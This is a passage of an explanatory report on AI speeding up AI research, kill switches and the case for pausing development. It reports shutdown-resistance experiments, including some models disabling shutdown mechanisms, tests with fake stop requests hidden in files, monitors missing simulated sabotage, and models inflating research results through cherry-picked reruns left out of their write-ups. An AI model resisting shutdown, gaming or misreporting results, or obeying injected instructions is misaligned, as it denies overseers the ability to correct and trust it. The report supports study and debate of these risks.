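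Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating training runs and keeping the best result. Results vary by chance from run to run, so even a useless method can seem to be an improvement when only the best of many runs is kept. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers had to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

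Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble implementing the idea even when they knew it.

This was a demanding test, and it covered only one invention. Published methods are the successes that remain after many human failures, and plenty of competent researchers would also have failed to match SDPO with the same budget. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

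*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents struggled to choose hypotheses and to recognize when an approach had failed.

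### How all three findings can be true

METR studied people working with AI, whereas Epoch AI studied models working without people. A large speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with a poor result for unaided models, because a model that can't choose a good research question can still write the code for someone who has chosen one. OpenAI's losses measure another company's progress at one stage of training, whatever caused that progress.

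A simple calculation shows how the unautomated work limits the gain. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and the rest stays the same. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 20 days for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Even if AI did its 80% of the work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 5. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

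| Change to the example | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI makes 80% of the work 100 times faster | 4.8 |
| AI makes 95% of the work 10 times faster | 6.9 |
| Checking the AI's results adds 10 days | 2.6 |

Extending AI to more of the work therefore speeds up development more than making it faster at what it already does. Checking is slow in comparison, and the misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that it will be necessary for some time. However, the calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If coding takes much less time, researchers can run many small experiments instead of debating at length which one to run. In a model that allows for such switching, the speedup in the first example is 10^0.8, or about 6.3.

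AI progress speeds up by less than AI researchers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows this by working backward from METR's estimate. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Better methods require both labor and experiments. If those matter equally, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

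Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with more than 90% of the work. This could still be consistent with Epoch AI's test, because choosing a direction might take a good researcher only a few hours a month.

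The same calculation gives a smaller effect for the 3.6-fold speed-up, with methods improving about 1.9 times as fast. If better methods accounted for half of past progress and more compute for the other half, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. So AI could help greatly with most of a researcher's daily work without doubling the pace of the field.

Some experimental evidence suggests that newer AI models help individuals work faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. But the pilot covered a single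 task and compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

### The skeptics' case

Salvaggio doubts that gains of this kind will lead to an explosion. Developers increasingly train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding, and then test them on similar tasks. Better coding scores therefore don't show that a model is getting better at the other things it would need to improve itself. This is a good objection to forecasts that extend METR's line far into the future, but a weaker one to the estimate itself, which METR limited to well-specified tasks. Besides, quite a lot of AI research has a checkable goal, such as a lower loss or a faster program.

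Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone beside its loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise. He argues that copies of one model tend to settle on the same ideas because they share the same training, so variety has to come from outside. The agents in the two case studies did get stuck in this way. At Anthropic, though, people still supply new directions, so the comparison applies to a future closed loop and not to the speed-up that METR measured.

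In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions whether benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, reflect real work at all. He compares benchmark estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks suggest that models can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data show, and 41 times as long as Google's. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Google's document for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

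Others expect AI to drive its own development soon. Cotra says that extending the acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Mowshowitz takes a similar extrapolation more seriously, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge the forecast. The evidence for a speed-up in 2026 is considerably stronger than the evidence that it will continue to compound.

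### Routine automation or true self-improvement?

Any rule about recursive self-improvement needs to define where that process begins. Jackson addresses this in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on security risks from new technology. She asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

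Looking at configurations is sensible because companies can use the same model in very different ways. One might have it suggest code that a person reviews, while another might let it choose experiments, run them and pass the results into the next training run. The second arrangement needs stronger safeguards even if its research is no faster, but it would not necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold, which depends on the pace of progress. A company could also double its pace and cross that threshold with a person approving every step.

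A regulator would probably need both kinds of line, one based on pace and one based on how the work is organized. Pace helps a regulator judge how much time remains for safety work, but it is hard to measure, and figures for a single company range from 1.1 to 2.9. The organization of the work is easier to inspect because an assessor can ask who approves a large training run and whether anyone reads the agents' results before the company uses them. Amodei's proposed speed limit, the wait before a company may use a new model to develop its successors, would directly restrict how the work is organized.

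## Is there a "kill switch" for a dangerous AI system?

No single switch exists. A company can stop a model that runs on its own servers, and in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users within hours. But nobody can halt AI development at every company at once. People use "kill switch" for all of these, so one expert can sound as if he is contradicting himself. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do", according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

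The Stanford panel discussed the question, but the remedies Stanford HAI attributes to the panel don't include a kill switch. People would need monitoring to know when to use a switch, and Ganguli said monitoring will become more important as models improve and interact in more complicated ways.

### Stopping one running model

A company that controls the servers can end the program, cut the power or disconnect the network. It can also cancel the passwords and permissions an agent relies on. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that does this for anything from a single request to an entire company account. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it.

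Someone has to notice a problem before a dangerous AI system can be shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor reads the agents' chains of thought and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

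Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors notice sabotage. It ran the monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitors would catch ordinary misbehavior, but an emergency stop that depends on such monitors will sometimes come too late.

A stop can also be incomplete. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and data centers to software and networks. Different organizations control different levels. Whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who can carry that out. During the July attack,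 no single organization had all of this information. OpenAI controlled the servers that ran the agents but didn't know about the attack, while Hugging Face knew about it but could only lock the agents out of its own systems.

The developer has no kill switch for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the attack, GLM's developer could not have turned that copy off. This independence helped Hugging Face but would help a criminal just as much. Only the owner of the machines, or someone with power over the owner, can stop a downloaded copy.

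In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) looked at how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. Two language models from different companies independently coded reports from a public database of AI incidents. They found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for analysis. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. The database covers many kinds of AI harm, so the 80% figure is poor evidence about frontier models in particular. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems.

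### When would a machine let itself be switched off?

A capable agent might interfere with its off switch even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, because it can't complete its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines what would remove this incentive.

In the off-switch game, a robot's only objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain how good a particular action would be for them. The robot can act immediately without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

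Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the person always judges correctly which it is. The first two lines below give the average value of acting and of waiting:

act at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

wait for a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

wait for a judge who errs with probability e: 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e

Waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth 2 more than acting, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

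The third line covers a person who sometimes blocks a good action or allows a bad one. In that case, waiting is better than acting only if the person's error rate, e, is below 2/11, or about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. If the chance of harm falls from 10% to 1%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate, so acting at once is better when e is above about 2%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational. This is worrying because people most need the switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

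Developers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, since it would then be little use. The result also depends on some strong assumptions:

- The robot's only goal is the person's benefit.
- The person chooses at least roughly in line with her own interests.
- There is a single decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

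If the robot could learn her wishes in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. The 2016 analysis of human error also relied on particular probability distributions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues called those distributions typically unrealistic in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and worked out the robot's choice for any distribution.

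The first assumption is the hardest to meet because training does not reliably make a person's benefit a language model's only goal, as reward hacking shows. The game describes a design worth aiming for, but only experiments can show how existing models behave.

### Do today's models resist shutdown?

Some AI models resist being shut down in tests, though how often depends heavily on the wording of their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a prominent experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

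Initially, these models had no instruction to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added one, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar test and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time with the original instructions and 84% of the time with a general warning to allow shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the math and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the team said it would wipe and replace the model. The same wording worked on o3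 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

The team concluded that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive and pointed instead to accidents caused by unclear instructions. One reader objected in the comments that a model could have a reason to avoid shutdown and still give more weight to a clear order. Developers can't write a clear order for every situation where such a reason might arise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because better instructions would help in both cases. Under either explanation, a stop command that an operator types in a hurry might not work.

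Another 2026 experiment is harder to explain by pressure to finish a task. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another model it had a history of friendly interactions with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts did not stress completing any task. A Google DeepMind team, by contrast, had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts lacked such language.

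Another source of confusion is whether a stop request is genuine. An agent that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy for an attacker to disable. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) cut off records of agents and developers doing programming work at various points and inserted a request to stop. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

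Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the model could not check who sent a stop request, and another with fake stop requests hidden in files or query results that the model read while working. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
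| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop, but none of those it could verify. This fits the view that much apparent resistance is reasonable doubt about whether a request is genuine. Gemini had the opposite problem and stopped at almost anyone's request.

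Doubt doesn't explain all the failures. In the tests built from real developers' sessions, 61% came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In nearly a fifth of the failures in this group, however, the model seemed to agree to stop but chose the wrong command.

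These figures measure what a model does when asked to stop. A company can end the program on its own servers without the model's agreement. Resistance becomes dangerous when an agent can reach the controls or persuade people not to use them, and *ShutdownMod* did not test for either. It also gave the models ordinary programming tasks, so it can't show how a model would behave if training had left it with a harmful goal.

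Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. The rating does not mean that the risk is small. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior outside the laboratory. Thorstad adds that the models Schlatter tested were only doing math, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

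### Withdrawing a model from all users

The company that runs a model can withdraw it, and a government can force the company to do so. The clearest case began on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and its sister model, Mythos. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

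The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process based on technical facts. It argued that the standard applied to Fable would prevent every frontier developer from releasing new models.

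Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

The shutdown was impressively fast, coming less than five hours after the order. It worked because the public could use Fable only through computers that Anthropic could cut off. If Anthropic had published the model for download, an order to the company would not have shut down the copies. Executives from Microsoft and Meta avoided the question when a UK House of Lords committee asked whether they could recall an unsafe model, according to PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions*.

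Withdrawing a model that people depend on is disruptive, even when it is technically easy. Anthropic said it was recalling a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "deeply jarring" for developers. Such disruption gives a company reason to hesitate, and it grows as customers build more of their services on one model. Vermeer thinks companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build.

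The withdrawal probably did little to slow AI development. Foreign employees' loss of access may have disrupted some research, but the order, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to stop training new models.

### Halting development across companies

Each company can stop its own training runs, as OpenAI did with some of its runs after the July attack. A government could order the companies in its territory to stop, one by one, if it had the legal power. Perez finds that no American law written for AI lets officials halt a system already in operation. Of the forty AI laws, policies and other instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

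Campaigners have wanted something broader for years. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would also run an emergency system in which officials would watch for signs of danger, alert regulators and developers, and then halt training or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills to time their response. Outside MAGIC, no model anywhere could be trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly the paper's estimate for ChatGPT. Frontier developers have long since passed that limit, so a government reviving the plan would need a new one.

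Miotti and Wasil both worked at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes separate switches for companies, governments and the international community. If one country's leader learned that models above a certain size were catastrophically dangerous, a hotline would let others shut down similar systems quickly. It also suggests switching off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill, with penalties for anyone who doesn't take part.

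At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained only voluntary safety commitments from leading companies. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) reported these as an agreement to a kill switch, but they gave no outside authority the power to activate one.

Controls built into chips could make a halt enforceable. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests requiring every data-center chip to receive a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating license in 2024. Existing versions would need much better protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips. Chips already in use without it would keep running.

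A kill switch has support from people who disagree about slowing AI development. Trump, who rejected a slowdown, has backed one, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, said he was "exactly right". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass the bill. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

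Opponents doubt that a kill switch would help, and some expect it to do harm. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that Britain's government rejected calls for one in September. If a country such as Britain acted alone, development would continue in the United States. A worldwide halt would avoid this problem, but only if governments could check that everyone had stopped.

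The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the most dramatic objection, that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A switch that could turn off every AI service would attract attackers, and *ShutdownMod* shows the danger on a small scale, with agents that stopped for fake requests. A sudden halt could also harm people who depend on the systems. Perez notes that chemical plants shut down in a planned sequence for a similar reason, because stopping abruptly can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent.

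Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The dispute over the Fable order involved all three questions. Drills could show how long a halt takes and which services fail, but officials would still have to decide, perhaps on incomplete evidence, whether a real emergency had begun.

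## Would extra time make AI safer?

Extra time would probably make AI safer if companies spent it on safety research, but nobody knows how long the hardest problems would take to solve. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while some of his critics think that would take many years. The waits Anthropic has accepted so far would probably add only weeks.

### Amodei's case for pacing

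The argument of his September essay runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI helps to build its successors.
2. The Hugging Face attack, along with milder incidents at other companies, shows that developers can't yet reliably make their agents behave.
3. Today's models are capable enough that researchers can learn from them how to make later ones safe.
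4. At the current pace, dangerous models could arrive before researchers have done that work.
5. Therefore, slowing down by even a year or two, and spending the time on alignment, would greatly reduce the risk.

METR's estimate for Anthropic supports the first premise, and the incident reports support the second. The inference from them to the conclusion is weak, because the premises don't show how much safer a year of research would make AI.

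In the essay, Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It is too early to check this forecast, because the window runs from March to September 2027. He presented it as a worry rather than a calculation, and it assumes that agents become more capable while their alignment stays about as poor.

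Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Metz and Schmidt (2023) reported in The New York Times. The letter described AI developers as "locked in an out-of-control race". Amodei's question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

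ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* raised similar doubts in 2023. But Amodei's answer is only partly convincing, because researchers already knew about reward hacking and could have studied it further. Governments could also have used the time to write rules and train inspectors, neither of which requires a capable model.

His reasoning resembles one of the objections to slowing down that Grace (2022) lists in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. If safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI exists, the best strategy might be to get as close as possible and then stop. This requires somebody to recognize the right moment and to be far enough ahead of competitors to stop. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use this way.

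Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They could check whether the company is keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

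*The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The companies may also have had commercial reasons for supporting it. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) allows that the call for pacing may be sincere, but adds that the companies could use the time to deal with the gaps that rapidly improving models leave behind. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. These points don't establish whether he is wrong about the risk, but they are reasons not to let AI companies decide alone how much time is enough.

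### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei names four areas that would benefit from extra time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Ball (2026) summarizes them in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The four areas differ considerably in how much time they need and in how easily anyone could tell that the time had been used well.

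Operational excellence means running AI development carefully, with working monitors, secure sandboxes and training tasks that don't reward cheating. The July attack was largely a failure of this kind. Progress is fairly easy to measure. Within a year, for example, Anthropic's monitors should miss far fewer simulated attacks, including attacks that their designers have never seen. Much of this work depends more on staff and attention than on a slower industry.

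Alignment research would have to change what the models themselves do. It would be a good sign if an agent reported that a task was impossible, even when cheating would earn a higher reward and no monitor was running. OpenAI's agents failed to do this. But success with today's models wouldn't prove that the same training would work on much more capable ones.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In a fair test of it, one team would train a model with a hidden flaw, and a second team would try to find the flaw by examining the model's internals, without knowing what to look for. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan and warned that AI as a whole was further ahead than efforts to understand it. He bet that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, or 2030 at the earliest. An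 extra year or two would help, but by his estimate it might not be enough.

The fourth area is testing, where progress would mean tests whose results predict how a model behaves in real use. Testing gets harder as models improve, because more capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding problems. This is perhaps the best argument for slowing down soon. OpenAI's Astra already reveals less in its chain of thought, so some experiments may be easier on today's models than on next year's.

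The Stanford panelists wanted the lagging science of AI behavior to get "far more human and financial investment", in Stanford HAI's words. Money can replace time to some extent. If a safety team of 100 gets an extra year, it can do 100 more person-years of work. A company could add the same amount of work by doubling the team for one year, without delaying a model.

Doubling the team won't halve the time to an answer, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and new staff take time to train. Doubling probably comes closest to halving the time in monitoring, where many people can attack and repair separate systems at once. A six-week delay without more staff gives the team only six more weeks of work.

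Companies also hope to use AI to speed up safety research. If that works, slowing AI down would delay some of that help. But somebody has to check what the AI produces, and both models in Epoch AI's test made their results look better than they were. A misleading safety result could persuade a company to release a dangerous model, which is worse than wasting money on a faster training method that works less well than claimed.

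### How much time would the proposals buy?

In November, Amodei suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days under his proposed speed limit. Meanwhile, Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported that the company had delayed a training run.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated what such measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the following median delays:

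| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. For a six-week delay to one pretraining run, Lifland's model gives only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

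These figures come from a simulation of events that have never happened, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible outcomes is wide. Still, the figures would have to be far too low for the waits to add the year or two in Amodei's argument. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes it might take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the most dangerous level. Even if every 14-day wait stopped all progress, six of them would add up to 12 weeks. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

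Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose researchers have the same chance each year of finding a dependable method, and would need m years on average. If developers then use the method, t extra years multiply the remaining risk by

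e^(−t/m)

With an average of 2 years, a two-year slowdown would cut the risk by about 63%. With an average of 5 years, the reduction would be about 33%, and with 20 years, only about 10%. These numbers aren't a forecast, because real research doesn't advance by one lucky discovery. But they show how two people can agree that time helps and still disagree about whether a two-year slowdown is enough.

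Nobody has a good estimate of m. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which also favors the longer estimates. The case for a year or two is much stronger for preventing another July attack than for making superintelligence safe.

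### Should developers stop altogether?

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He originally said that Amodei wants to slow to 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 km/h to 85.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like modern methods would kill everyone. If they are right, slowing development only delays the disaster unless researchers first find a fundamentally better method. Benefits such as a cure for cancer also wouldn't count in favor of building it, because no one would be alive to receive them.

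The two writers want a narrower ban than the book's title might suggest. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, says people could keep ChatGPT and other current tools. It also favors exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and doesn't become dangerously general. Better verification would allow more kinds of AI work to continue. The writers aren't hostile to technology in general, and they think the United States regulates medicine, housing and nuclear power far too much.

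Their conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Goertzel, who has long worked on artificial general intelligence, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. No experiment can settle this in advance. But a person can favor stopping without being certain of disaster. Most people would find Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% far too high if it were the chance of an airliner crashing.

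Lifland favors something between pacing and a lasting ban. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. At a DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, another panelist, replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

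Hodak's objection is weaker for now than it sounds, because inspectors could watch the large data centers that frontier training needs and leave home computers alone. It would get stronger during a long ban if researchers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips, because inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller sites.

Grace lists human cloning, some genetic research and much of nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, sometimes without an explicit international agreement. She also criticizes the habit of dismissing any delay that can't last forever. But few of her examples promised as much money or power as AI does. In Tribe (2026), *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in New Zealand, makes a related point about the ozone layer. He says countries succeeded in protecting it because they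 had a clear alternative and acting cost them much less.

### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating control of it in a few hands. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

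Resilience has an advantage over pacing because it doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the July attack, for example. Better defenses at every company would help against careless developers, criminals and foreign governments alike. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and said it "must become central". The paper described alignment as only one of the defenses society needs.

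They also expect AI to transform society more slowly than its capabilities grow, because people and organizations change slowly. If they are right, the world already has some of the extra time that Amodei wants. But that time doesn't help much with risks inside AI companies. The agents in the July attack, most of them running on an unreleased model, did damage without hospitals or banks having to adopt them first.

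Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a later note, he argues that the human bottleneck in AI research is good because it keeps people in control. He thinks regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, would be better than limiting compute. His view on this is close to Amodei's, although Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near.

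Pacing and resilience can also support each other. Slower AI development gives companies more time to repair old software and governments more time to train staff, and it gives attackers fewer new abilities each year. But if governments delay AI without strengthening defenses, they will waste much of the benefit.

### The price of waiting

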